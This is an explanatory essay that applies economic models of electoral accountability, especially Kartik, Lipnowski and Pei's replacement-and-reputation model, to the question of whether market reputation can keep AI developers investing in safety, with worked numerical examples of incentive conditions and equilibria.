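# Reputation and replacement in repeated elections as a model of AI developers' safety effort

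## Why compare AI developers with elected officials?

The field of electoral accountability, part of political economy, studies how far voters can get good conduct from officeholders when their main power is to re-elect or dismiss them. Economists and political scientists have modeled this problem mathematically since the 1970s. The models also fit relationships outside politics where people depend on work they cannot watch, judge it by its results, and can do little about bad work except take their support elsewhere. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) gives the examples of a board that fires a poorly performing chief executive and patients who switch health-care providers after bad service.

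Companies that develop advanced AI, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be in a similar position to elected officials. Their customers and many other people depend on the care they take to prevent harm, but hardly any of these people can observe it. A dissatisfied customer can switch to a rival, roughly as a voter can vote for a different candidate.

How closely AI developers resemble elected officials depends on what accountability requires. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, sets two conditions: there is an understanding that one party, the agent, must act on behalf of another, the principal, and the principal has some formal or informal means of rewarding or punishing the agent. An elected politician meets both. A developer plausibly meets both towards a paying customer, who has a contract and can cancel it. It is less clear whether a developer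 meets them towards everyone else. For example, someone depicted in an AI-generated sexual image may have no dealings with the developer, and so no subscription to cancel.

### What safety effort is

Safety effort is costly work by a developer that lowers the chance of harm from its AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to shape, lists the main techniques. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as information on biological threats, from a model's training data. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests and have people attack it before release to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. After release, they can run filters and monitor for misuse. Delaying a release for more testing also counts as safety effort, because the developer may lose customers to rivals in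 the meantime.

All of this takes resources, and filters alone need extra computing power. A developer shirks when it saves those resources while appearing to spend them. For example, it might cut red-teaming from three weeks to one but describe it afterwards in the same words.

Anyone can quickly check whether an AI model writes working code. It is much harder to check whether its developer tested it properly, because the main result of care is that harm doesn't happen. A year without known incidents could mean that the safeguards worked, that the developer was lucky, or that nobody has noticed the harm yet. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans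 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but as of February 2026 there were no standardised external audits of whether they followed those plans.

Public test scores supply only part of the missing information. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the unadjusted models on standard benchmarks.

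### The case for reputation, and the case against

Some hope that developers will keep up safety effort anyway, because their reputations depend on it and their sales depend on their reputations, but the evidence for this is thin. Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, is quoted as saying "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a digest of a WIRED article. The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. But a founder has an interest in the claim, and corporate buyers may want a product that will not embarrass them, which is less than wanting one that harms nobody. Time's *Inside Anthropic* also reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had grown concerned that market incentives could undermine safety.

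There is a more careful version of the argument. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that put a chatbot in front of their customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers a loss of reputation or a regulatory penalty. Both the agency and the provider can reduce the risk by paying for more safety training. Tsoy writes the agency's cost per unit of output as

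a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and b/n^β is the extra cost that imperfect training leaves behind. The exponent β sets how quickly more data helps. If β were one half, four times the data would halve the extra cost.

In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. But the provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit of making its model safer. This is a problem for the hopeful view, since the provider corresponds to an AI developer. Tsoy's main model may understate developers' incentives to invest in safety, however, because accidents in it do not directly damage the provider's reputation, whereas large developers also sell to the public under their own names.

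Tsoy sets catastrophic risks aside and deals with lower-impact errors. The firms' safety costs also rise in step with the number of accidents, which makes sense only if somebody notices the accidents and knows whom to blame. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this holds in general, writing that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". A botched booking has none of these features, but a fraudulent message is hard to trace if nobody can tell which company's model wrote it, and a slight worsening of millions of people's judgement is so diffuse that no single person has much reason to complain.

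AI products can also harm third parties, people who are not customers, staff or investors of the firm responsible. Bengio and colleagues give the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, which causes victims psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Economists call this a market failure. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition makes it worse, since a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Courts might make developers pay, but responsibility is spread across those who build the model, build applications on it, deploy those applications and use them, and it remains unclear how well existing liability law deals with this.

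The passage is a cautious synthesis, hedged with "may", and it contains no estimate of how far safety effort falls short. It is also compatible with Tsoy's result, since reputation could work well for the travel agency's chatbot and badly for the fraudulent message.

### Hidden action and hidden type

Economists divide the underlying problem into two parts. The first is moral hazard, or hidden action, which arises when one person's actions affect another who cannot observe them. A minister can overpay a road contractor in return for a later job without the road's users seeing the deal. Similarly, customers cannot see whether a developer shortened its safety tests before launching a product.

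Adverse selection, or hidden type, arises when people cannot tell what sort of person or firm they are dealing with. Two candidates may both promise honesty, but only one would stay honest with nobody looking. In the same way, two developers may publish similar safety commitments, but only one would keep them even after a rival launched first. In the models, a good type makes the effort whether or not anyone is watching, while an opportunist values the position but dislikes effort, and works only when the threat of losing the position makes it worthwhile.

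Olken (2012), in *Voting*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives the opportunist's calculation in one line. The officeholder works if

B × [Pr(re-elected if working) − Pr(re-elected if slacking)] ≥ b

where Pr stands for probability, B is the value of re-election and b is what the officeholder gains by slacking. Suppose re-election is worth 10 and effort raises the chance of it from 50 to 70 per cent. Effort then earns 2, and the officeholder slacks if slacking is worth more than that. The bracket is where untraceable harm matters. If voters or customers cannot connect bad results to the one responsible, working and slacking lead to nearly the same chance of survival, and even a very valuable position gives little reason to work.

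The value of keeping a position lies mostly in the future, so patience matters as well. A person's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a benefit for each period they have to wait for it. At δ = 0.9 with yearly periods, 100 next year counts as 90 now, and 100 in ten years as about 35. A position that gives a benefit of 1 every year forever, starting today, is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. That is 10 to someone with δ = 0.9 but only 2 to someone with δ = 0.5, who therefore has much less to lose. Delay also weakens punishment, so at δ = 0.9 a penalty that arrives in ten years deters about a third as much as one that arrives today.

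Observers have to learn from results, and in the models they do so by Bayes' rule. They start with a probability that someone is a good type, compare how likely the latest result would be from a good type and from an opportunist, and shift the probability towards the type that produces such a result more often. In these models, a person's reputation is this probability, updated after each result. If one newcomer in five is a good type, good types deliver a good year nine times in ten, and shirking opportunists deliver one six times in ten, the probability that a newcomer is a good type rises from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent after one good year, or falls to about 6 per cent after one bad year.

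If opportunists work as hard as good types, observers get the effort they want. But both types then deliver good years equally often, so observers learn nothing from the results about which type they have hired, and the probability stays at 20 per cent whatever happens.

An equilibrium is a pattern of conduct and beliefs on both sides in which nobody can do better by changing only their own conduct, and the beliefs fit the conduct. It need not be a good outcome, and there can be more than one. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that two societies with identical institutions could settle into different equilibria, in which their politicians put in different amounts of effort.

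### From the threat of dismissal to the long run

The early models dealt with hidden action or something even simpler. *The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models a self-interested officeholder who receives a salary and also what Barro calls political income, such as campaign contributions or the promise of a job from contractors whom the government overpays. This income grows with public spending, so the officeholder wants to spend more than the public does. Voters respond by threatening to remove anyone who spends above a certain level. Barro concluded that the threat works only partly, even with many rival candidates, and that how well it works depends on factors such as the salary, the frequency of elections and the amount of political income available.

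Barro's voters can see what the officeholder does, but the voter in Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) sees only their own well-being, which is the officeholder's action multiplied by circumstances. The voter sets a threshold and re-elects any officeholder whose results reach it. The officeholder sees the circumstances before acting and does just enough to reach the threshold. If the threshold is 12, the officeholder needs an action of 2 when circumstances are 6, and an action of 4 when they are worse, at 3. If circumstances are bad enough, the officeholder gives up and does nothing. This happens more often when the threshold is too high, while a threshold that is too low lets the officeholder win re-election with little effort.

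Ferejohn also dropped Barro's assumption that everyone knows when a political career will end. A politician in a known final term has no election left to fear, so voters who foresee this refuse to grant that term. The term before it then becomes the last in practice, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term, so the threat of being voted out fails throughout the career. This reasoning requires a known final term, so it doesn't apply in Ferejohn's model.

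Politicians in Ferejohn's model are all alike, so voting one out serves only to warn the next. Fearon argued that voters also use elections to select good politicians, and Kartik and colleagues credit Fearon with popularising that idea. The two purposes can conflict. Ashworth and colleagues study politicians who differ in ability. They find that where effort can substitute for ability, more effort makes results less informative about who is able, so voters become worse at choosing whom to keep.

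Banks and Sundaram (1993), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in a Repeated Elections Model*, combined hidden action and hidden type over a long run of elections. According to Kartik and colleagues, much of the later work on selection uses two periods or a two-term limit, which simplifies the mathematics. In the two-period model of Ashworth and colleagues, whoever holds office in the second period always makes the least possible effort, because no election follows. Such a model can explain a good first term but not whether good conduct lasts. Duggan and Martinelli (2017), in their survey *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections*, likewise find that term limits weaken the tendency of repeated elections to make government responsive. The lack of an account of lasting good conduct matters more for developers, since companies have no term limits.

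Berliant and Duggan (2008), in *Dynamic Political Agency with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, proved that an equilibrium exists in an infinite sequence of elections with both problems. In that equilibrium, the past matters only through what voters believe about the incumbent's type. The proof leaves open whether voters end up well served. Kartik and colleagues know of only one earlier paper, by Anesi and Buisseret in 2022, in which selection brings voters close to the best outcome in the long run. That paper shows this for only one equilibrium and assumes that voters and politicians are almost perfectly patient. Kartik and colleagues instead assume that each voter looks no further than the current term, and they study what happens in the long run across all equilibria.

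## How does the model work, and when can the threat of replacement keep an opportunist working?

Kartik and colleagues' model runs over an endless series of periods, or terms of office. One politician holds office in each period, and an unlimited supply of others could take over. Each newcomer is a good type with probability π0 and otherwise an opportunist, and only the newcomer knows which. The paper does not discuss AI, so any implications for developers rest on argument rather than proof.

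### One period, step by step

Each period after the first has four steps:

1. A voter looks at the incumbent's record, which consists of the results from every period the incumbent has spent in office.
2. The voter either keeps the incumbent or brings in a newcomer. Replacement costs the voter c, and a politician who loses office can never return.
3. Whoever now holds office secretly works or shirks. Good types always work.
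4. A result appears that everyone can see. It joins the officeholder's record, and the next period begins with a new voter.

Results depend partly on luck. Effort makes some results more likely, but a politician who works can still get any result, so a bad one never proves shirking. For example, an economy can shrink even when the finance minister is diligent.

In each period, the officeholder either works (a = 1) or shirks (a = 0). The voter gets a, minus c if there was a replacement. A politician gets 1 − κa in each period in office and 0 in every period after removal, so κ (kappa) is the share of the benefit of office that a politician gives up by working. At κ = 0.3, a politician who works keeps 0.7 of the benefit and one who shirks keeps all of it. For a developer, κ would be the share of the benefit from its customers' business that it gives up for safety effort.

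Each voter lives for one period and wants effort in that period only. If the incumbent has reputation π, and an opportunist with the same record would work with probability σ, then the effort the voter can expect from keeping the incumbent is

π + (1 − π)σ

A voter who replaces the incumbent gets the outside option, which is the same sum for a newcomer, minus c. The voter chooses whichever is larger. Voters in this model don't keep a doubtful incumbent to learn more about them, or dismiss a satisfactory one to warn successors, as voters with a longer horizon might. A threat of dismissal therefore works only if the voter who has to carry it out would benefit from doing so.

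Kartik and colleagues assume that c is smaller than both π0 and 1 − π0. Because c is below π0, a voter who is sure that the incumbent will shirk prefers a newcomer, even if only good-type newcomers work. Because c is below 1 − π0, a voter prefers a newcomer who is certain to work over an incumbent who has a newcomer's reputation and will work only if they are a good type. If one newcomer in five is a good type, c must be below 0.2, which means the voter loses less by changing the officeholder than a fifth of what a period of effort is worth.

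They also consider only equilibria in which behavior depends solely on the current incumbent's record. Voters treat all newcomers alike, regardless of the date or what their predecessors did, and opportunists with the same record behave alike. This assumption is standard in the study of elections, but it excludes some patterns that seem likely among companies, such as customers trusting other AI developers less after a scandal at one of them. Within these limits, Kartik and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium always exists.

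### Why voters do not simply dismiss everyone

Many models of trust have an equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort because nobody would trust them anyway. This model might seem to have one too. Voters would dismiss every politician after one period whatever the result, so opportunists would have no reason to work, and voters would lose nothing by dismissing them.

The good types rule this out. If opportunists never work, a good year raises a newcomer's reputation from 20 to 27 per cent in the earlier example. The next voter then expects effort of 0.27 from this incumbent and 0.20 from a newcomer, and would also lose c by switching. The voter therefore keeps the incumbent, which contradicts "always replace". After a bad year the incumbent's reputation is 6 per cent, and the voter replaces them as long as c is below 0.14.

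When good results help a politician stay in office, opportunists have some reason to produce them. Kartik and colleagues point out that if effort and replacement are small burdens and results reflect effort very accurately, newly installed opportunists must work at least some of the time. This requires some politicians to be good types. If every politician is an opportunist, there is always an equilibrium in which all of them shirk forever, however patient they are and however closely voters watch.

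If opportunists in the example worked half the time, voters would learn less, and a good year would raise a newcomer's reputation only from 20 to 23 per cent.

### The incentive condition

We can test whether the threat of dismissal is ever enough by assuming that voters expect everyone to work, then looking for a dismissal rule that would make an opportunist work in every period.

Let f1(s) be the probability of result s after work, and f0(s) its probability after shirking. Let v(s) be what the future is worth to the opportunist after result s, which is the chance of staying in office multiplied by the value of the position. Working pays if

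1 − κ + δ Σ f1(s)v(s) ≥ 1 + δ Σ f0(s)v(s)

where Σ means adding up over all possible results. On the left is the benefit of office after the cost of effort, plus the discounted future that follows work. On the right is the full benefit, plus the discounted future that follows shirking. Rearranging gives

δ Σ [f1(s) − f0(s)]v(s) ≥ κ

so effort has to improve the opportunist's prospects by at least as much as it costs. It is enough to check a single period of shirking, because someone who cannot gain by shirking once cannot gain by doing it repeatedly.

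This has the same shape as the one-line calculation in Olken's lectures, but Olken took the value of re-election as given. Here it depends on how voters will behave later, and that sets a limit on it. Voters cannot pay bonuses. The most they can do for a politician with a good result is to let them stay, so no v(s) can be larger than the value of the position itself:

1 − κ + δ Σ f1(s)v(s) ≥ v(s), for every result s

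The incentive condition holds if some set of nonnegative values v(s) satisfies both inequalities. Kartik and colleagues call it Condition FEI, for "full effort incentives". They multiply every value by 1 − δ, which doesn't change the comparisons.

Kartik and colleagues prove that if any dismissal rule can keep opportunists working, then a simple one can. A simple rule divides results into passes and fails, dismisses the incumbent after the first fail, and never dismisses anyone after a pass. Every result that is at least as likely after work as after shirking counts as a pass. Rules that forgive a first failure or let long-serving politicians build up credit therefore can't keep opportunists working unless some simple rule can too.

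The condition does not contain π0 or c. When everyone works, results don't reveal who is a good type, so the number of good types doesn't affect an opportunist's calculation. Whether the threat of losing customers can keep an opportunistic developer careful would therefore depend on its patience, its costs and what customers can learn, not on how many of its rivals are conscientious.

### Pass or fail

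The simplest case has two results, pass and fail. A politician who works passes with probability p, and one who shirks fails with probability p, where p is between one half and 1. If p is 0.9, the result matches the politician's effort nine times in ten.

Let W be the value of the position to someone who always works and who stays until the first fail. It consists of this period's benefit plus the discounted chance of still having the position in the next period:

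W = 1 − κ + δpW, so W = (1 − κ)/(1 − δp)

Shirking lowers the chance of a pass from p to 1 − p, a fall of 2p − 1. Working therefore pays if

δ(2p − 1)W ≥ κ

Putting in the value of W and multiplying both sides by 1 − δp gives

δ(2p − 1)(1 − κ) ≥ κ − δpκ

and collecting the terms with δ on the left gives

δ[(2p − 1)(1 − κ) + pκ] ≥ κ

The bracket equals p − (1 − p)(1 − κ), so the condition is

δ ≥ κ/(p − (1 − p)(1 − κ))

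Kartik and colleagues state this formula without putting numbers into it. The values below are made up to show how it behaves.

| Accuracy of results, p | Lowest δ at which an opportunist works, if κ = 0.3 | Effort cost that even unlimited patience cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 or more |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.89 or more |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.67 or more |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.33 or more |
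| 0.55 | none | 0.18 or more |

For an opportunist with δ = 0.5 and κ = 0.3, the position is worth 1.27 at p = 0.9 if they always work. Shirking once and then working again would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.27, or about 1.06, so they work. At p = 0.6, always working is worth only 1.00, because they can expect to lose the position soon through bad luck. Shirking once is now worth 1.20, so they shirk. Less accurate results make shirking harder to notice and the position less worth protecting.

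The last column of the table comes from letting δ approach 1. The required δ is below 1 only if κ is smaller than p − (1 − p)(1 − κ), which simplifies to

κ < 2 − 1/p

Even an infinitely patient politician will give up only a limited amount to stay in office, because a short career can't be worth much. At p = 0.6, a politician who always works still fails four times in ten and so lasts only two and a half periods on average.

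### Dismissing people who did nothing wrong

When the incentive condition holds, there is an equilibrium in which everyone works. Failure is then always bad luck, yet voters dismiss incumbents who fail, knowing they are blameless. At p = 0.9, voters dismiss one incumbent in ten each period, and they dismiss good types as often as opportunists.

In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues construct, the voter pays c to remove an incumbent who failed, even though the incumbent worked. Everyone expects an incumbent who has failed to lose office at the next opportunity, whatever they do in the meantime, so an opportunist who was kept would have no reason to work and would shirk. The incumbent would therefore work only if they are a good type, while a newcomer is certain to work. The voter chooses the newcomer, which confirms the expectation that incumbents who fail will be removed.

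This also requires voters to believe the worst of anyone who stays in office when they should have left. Kartik and colleagues' definition of equilibrium allows this belief because the situation never arises if everyone behaves as expected, so voters never see evidence against it. A stricter definition would restrict what voters can believe in that situation.

Applying this construction to AI developers requires a strong assumption about customers. They would have to leave a developer after a bad result even when they believed it had been careful, because they expected other customers to leave too.

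### What goes wrong when the condition fails

If the condition fails, voters can get an opportunist to work for a while, but only by making promises that keep growing. Suppose that κ = 0.3, p = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, just short of the 0.94 that the condition requires. Work is worthwhile only if the future after a pass is worth at least 1.67 more than the future after a fail, since 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.67 = 0.3. The future after a fail cannot be worth less than 0, so the future after a pass must be worth at least 1.67.

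In the next period, voters have to provide a position worth 1.67 to an opportunist who is still working. They can do this only by promising a position worth at least 1.74 after another pass, 1.82 after a second, and so on. After 25 passes in a row, they would have to promise more than 10 to get one more period of work. But no position can be worth more than 10, the value of holding office forever without working, so the opportunist must shirk at some point in the run.

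Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that, whenever the condition fails, an opportunist who keeps getting the most favourable treatment will shirk at least once within a fixed number of periods. If c is also small enough, then in every equilibrium opportunists shirk in their first period with at least some minimum probability. They may still work in many other periods.

### Rare accidents

Even a careless developer will usually get through a year without a serious accident, so pass-or-fail results that are equally accurate for work and shirking describe safety poorly. In a better version, accidents are rare in any period but more likely when the developer shirks (probability q0) than when it works (probability q1). Customers leave after the first accident.

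The algebra follows the same steps. The value of the position to someone who always works is

W = 1 − κ + δ(1 − q1)W, so W = (1 − κ)/(1 − δ(1 − q1))

Shirking raises the risk of losing the position by q0 − q1, so working pays if δ(q0 − q1)W ≥ κ. Substituting W and collecting the terms with δ gives

δ ≥ κ/(κ(1 − q1) + (1 − κ)(q0 − q1))

The pass-or-fail formula is the special case in which q1 = 1 − p and q0 = p.

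In another made-up example, safety effort uses up a tenth of the benefit of the position, so κ = 0.1, and the probability of an accident each period is 0.5 per cent with effort and 2 per cent without it. The denominator is 0.1 × 0.995 + 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.113, so δ must be at least 0.1/0.113, or 0.885. At that threshold, the position is worth about 7.5 times its one-period benefit. Shirking raises the risk of losing it by 1.5 percentage points, and the discounted expected loss equals the 0.1 saved.

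If accidents were ten times rarer for everyone, at 0.05 per cent with effort and 0.2 per cent without, the denominator would fall to 0.1013 and the required δ would rise to 0.987. An accident would be as strong a sign of shirking as before, since shirkers would still have four times as many. The required δ would rise because a shirker could expect to last 500 periods before the first accident, compared with 50 in the original example.

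The same condition is easier to read as a limit on the interest rate at which the developer discounts the future, which is (1 − δ)/δ per period:

(1 − δ)/δ ≤ (1 − κ)(q0 − q1)/κ − q1

If each period is a year, the limit is 13 per cent a year in the original example. It falls to 1.3 per cent when accidents are ten times rarer, because dividing both probabilities by ten divides the right-hand side by ten. A developer that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would make the effort in the original example but not when accidents are ten times rarer.

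Harm that is hard to trace also weakens the incentive to be careful. If customers connect only one accident in ten with the right company, and that rate is the same for careful and careless developers, the incentive is as weak as if accidents were ten times rarer.

Making the rare accidents very large doesn't give an opportunist more reason to work either. The worst voters can do to a politician in this model is remove them, and they can already do that after a small accident. In the model, then, a developer that could cause a disaster has no more to lose than one that could cause an embarrassment. Fines or legal liability might change that, but the model doesn't include them.

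### Rarer accidents or shorter periods?

The tenfold comparison keeps the length of a period fixed. Shorter periods also make accidents rarer per period, but they hardly change the condition. With monthly periods, the chance of an accident and the interest rate per period are both about a twelfth of their yearly values, so both sides of the inequality shrink together. Accidents must be rarer per year, not just per period, to make discipline harder to sustain.

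Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, reach an inequality of the same form. In their model, a long-lived player deals with a series of partners who each appear once, and the partners stop cooperating permanently if the results look bad enough. There are no elections or good types. The player's loss when trust ends corresponds to 1 − κ, and its gain from cheating corresponds to κ. The similarity suggests that the inequality belongs to the general problem of controlling a long-lived party by threatening to end the relationship.

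Shorter periods, however, have an effect of their own, because they change how much evidence people can collect before anyone acts on it. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before information comes out. The three are equivalent if partners can observe each other perfectly. If they cannot, a lower interest rate always allows more cooperation, but the other two changes allow less when the interest rate is already low.

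Slower judgement can help, as a made-up example shows. Suppose results are pass-or-fail, with p = 0.6 and κ = 0.4. Because κ is above the table's limit of 0.33, no amount of patience will make an opportunist work. But suppose the politician must choose one level of effort for three periods at a time, and voters dismiss only those who fail all three. The probability of failing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, for someone who works and 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, for someone who shirks. The accident formula gives a required δ of 0.86 for each block of three periods, or about 0.95 for each original period. Discipline becomes possible because voters dismiss far fewer people by mistake.

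An AI developer decides how thoroughly to test each model before releasing it, so the natural period might be the time between major releases. Customers who react to every news story would then be using a worse test of the developer than customers who wait and judge the release as a whole.

The threat of replacement also works better when the rare events are bad news than when they are good news. Fudenberg and Levine find that rare bad news can support cooperation even when periods become very short, but rare good news cannot. The replacement model gives a similar contrast. Suppose voters look for safety breakthroughs, which have a probability of 2 per cent in a period of work and 0.5 per cent in a period of shirking. Voters can then punish shirking only by dismissing people who have had no breakthrough, which is nearly everyone. Even an infinitely patient opportunist would work only if κ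 were below about 0.015. If voters instead look for accidents, with a probability of 0.5 per cent in a period of work and 2 per cent in a period of shirking, the limit is 0.75. Safety is a fairly favourable case in this respect, because its rare events are mostly accidents.

Some results, such as a company's sales, are the running total of many small influences rather than single accidents or breakthroughs. Fudenberg and Levine find that if effort changes only the average of such a total, cooperation is impossible when results are judged very frequently. If cheating also makes the total more erratic, extreme values are evidence of cheating, and cooperation becomes possible.

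### The main theorem

Kartik and colleagues judge an equilibrium by two standards. It has full effort if every incumbent works in every period. It meets the weaker standard, eventual full effort, if every incumbent works in every period after some date. That date is random and can be arbitrarily late.

Their Theorem 1 states that the following three claims are equivalent, so that if one is true, all of them are:

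- The incentive condition fails.
- No equilibrium has full effort.
- Every equilibrium has eventual full effort.

The table sets out what this means for the two cases.

| | Full effort | Eventual full effort |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive condition holds | Some equilibria, but not all | Some equilibria, but not all |
| Incentive condition fails | No equilibrium | Every equilibrium |

The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper as a working paper in April 2026, and that version's abstract describes the same results as the December 2025 abstract.

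The top row contains the equilibrium in which voters dismiss any incumbent after the first failure and everyone works. It also contains one in which voters eventually replace every incumbent, including the good types, and some of the newcomers shirk. In the bottom row, opportunists shirk often enough for voters to identify them, so voters eventually remove each of them and some good type stays in office forever.

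Therefore, no combination of patience, cost and monitoring guarantees full effort from the start, and none makes lasting good conduct impossible. Both claims depend on the assumptions above, including that some newcomers are good types and that c is small.

The theorem implies that better monitoring can make permanent effort less certain. With κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.8, the incentive condition fails at p = 0.6, where it requires a δ of at least 0.94, and every equilibrium ends in permanent effort. If p rises to 0.9, the condition holds. Full effort from the first period is then possible, but permanent effort is no longer certain. Which outcome a society gets depends on what voters and politicians expect of each other.

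It also means that rare, hard-to-trace accidents do not rule out reputation as a source of safety effort. If such accidents make the incentive condition fail for AI developers, developers belong in the bottom row, where the model guarantees full effort eventually, but not by any particular date. With accidents as rare as in the second example, a shirking developer could expect to keep its customers for 500 periods before the first accident gave them a reason to leave.

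## Why can shirking persist where discipline is possible?

When the incentive condition holds, full effort is possible, but Kartik and colleagues also construct an equilibrium in which shirking never stops.

In the simplest version there are two results, pass and fail, and an incumbent's treatment depends on the record:

- **No record.** An opportunist who has just taken office works with some probability and otherwise shirks.
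- **Only fails.** Voters dismiss the incumbent with a fixed probability. An opportunist who survives again works with some probability.
- **A pass, and no fail since.** Voters keep the incumbent, and even an opportunist works.
- **A fail after a pass.** Voters dismiss the incumbent for certain. An opportunist whom they kept by mistake would shirk.

Kartik and colleagues describe this pattern without numbers. The table gives a made-up example with δ = 0.5, κ = 0.3 and p = 0.9, so the incentive condition holds. One newcomer in five is a good type, replacement costs 0.05, and opportunistic newcomers work half the time.

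| Record | Reputation | What voters do | Chance that an opportunist works | Effort expected from the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | 50% | 0.60 |
| One fail | 5% | Dismiss 60% of the time | 53% | 0.55 |
| Two fails | 1% | Dismiss 60% of the time | 55% | 0.55 |
| Passes only | 31% | Keep | 100% | 1.00 |
| One fail, then passes | 8% | Keep | 100% | 1.00 |
| Passes, then one fail | 31% | Dismiss | 0% | 0.31 |

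After the first pass, voters expect both types to work, so the incumbent's reputation stops changing. Voters still dismiss the incumbent after the next fail, as in the full-effort equilibrium.

### Why nobody gains by changing course

A voter can expect effort of 0.60 from a newcomer but loses 0.05 by replacing the incumbent. The voter therefore keeps incumbents expected to deliver more than 0.55 and dismisses those expected to deliver less. Incumbents who have only failed are expected to deliver exactly 0.55, so dismissing 60 per cent of them is as good for voters as any other choice. For expected effort to stay at 0.55, opportunists must work slightly more often as their reputation falls.

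An opportunist with a pass on record is in the same situation as in the full-effort equilibrium. The position is worth 1.27, so they work to protect it. After the next fail, they no longer have this reason to work.

Newcomers are in between. A pass gives them the position worth 1.27. A fail leaves them a 40 per cent chance of keeping a position worth 1.30, which comes to 0.52. Working raises the chance of a pass by 80 percentage points, and the reward arrives one period later, so effort earns

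0.5 × 0.8 × (1.27 − 0.52) = 0.30

which is exactly what it costs. Opportunistic newcomers are therefore willing to work half the time.

Shirking can persist because newcomers who fail can get a second chance. If voters dismissed every newcomer who failed, effort would earn 0.51 and all newcomers would work. But no single voter has a reason to be stricter, because after the cost of replacement, dismissing a failed newcomer brings that voter no more effort than keeping them.

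Shirking keeps recurring because every incumbent is eventually replaced by a newcomer who may shirk. In this example, an incumbent who works still fails one period in ten, and the first fail after a pass ends their career. Good types last about 10 periods on average and opportunists about 7.5.

Shirking need not be frequent. In the example, officeholders shirk in about 6 per cent of periods, because most incumbents soon get a pass and then work until they leave. Other equilibria could have more shirking. Kartik and colleagues show only that average effort stays below the maximum in the equilibrium they construct.

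### Dismissing incumbents with good reputations

In the table, voters keep an incumbent who is 8 per cent likely to be a good type and dismiss one who is 31 per cent likely to be, although a newcomer is 20 per cent likely to be. They are right to do so because they want effort in the current period. If they are opportunists, the first incumbent will work, the second will shirk, and a newcomer will work half the time.

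Kartik and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that whenever an equilibrium fails to reach permanent effort, voters must sometimes dismiss an incumbent whose reputation is above the prior.

The proof starts from the fact that every opportunist eventually loses office. If good types had any chance of staying forever, one eventually would, and effort would then be permanent. So if effort never becomes permanent, every good type must eventually lose office too.

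Under Bayes' rule, a reputation can rise or fall, but its expected value never changes, so the reputations of incumbents at the moment of dismissal must average to the prior. Some incumbents therefore leave with a reputation better than the prior, unless all leave with exactly the prior, which happens only if everyone always works and voters learn nothing. In the example, where the prior is 20 per cent, 58 per cent of incumbents leave with a reputation of 31 per cent and the rest with an average of about 5 per cent.

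In the model, shirking is certain to end if voters never dismiss anyone whose record makes them a better bet than a newcomer. One way to recognise the problem in practice is therefore to look for such dismissals.

### Norms

The good and bad equilibria exist under the same conditions. In the example, people in both equilibria keep an incumbent with a pass on record until the next fail. The equilibria differ in what people expect of newcomers and how much they forgive newcomers.

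Kartik and colleagues therefore attribute the long-run outcome to political norms, meaning self-fulfilling expectations. They call the bad case a "trap of excessive turnover". Nobody has to organise it, because each voter makes the best choice for the current period.

Kartik and colleagues suggest that the same thing could happen in a civil service. If each new government is expected to replace senior officials, officials have less reason to build a reputation, and their poor work then seems to justify replacing them. Kartik and colleagues say this fits evidence from Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) that links changes of governing politicians to staff turnover and worse public services. Simpler explanations, such as new staff lacking experience, could also account for that evidence.

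In the analogous case for AI developers, customers would expect new companies to cut corners, forgive some of their early failures, and abandon an established company after one accident. Customers would have to believe that a developer stops paying for safety once it has lost their trust. It might stop, or it might spend more to win them back.

### Does the bad equilibrium depend on odd behavior?

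The construction needs politicians who randomise. Proposition 2 implies that if they never do, every equilibrium ends in permanent effort. If opportunistic newcomers always shirked, voters would never dismiss an incumbent with a reputation above the prior, because that incumbent would be a better choice than a newcomer. If opportunistic newcomers always worked, voters would keep only incumbents who were also going to work.

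Voters would see the same results if half of the opportunists worked in their first period and the other half shirked, so newcomers don't literally have to toss coins. The voters' 60 per cent is harder to defend, because an indifferent voter has no particular reason to pick the one number that also makes newcomers indifferent.

Kartik and colleagues reply that they see "no compelling reason to exclude mixed strategies", meaning strategies that involve randomising. They point out that without randomising, there may be no equilibrium when the incentive condition fails. That is a good reason to allow randomising in the model, but a weaker reason to expect it when the condition holds, since there is then an equilibrium with full effort and no randomising.

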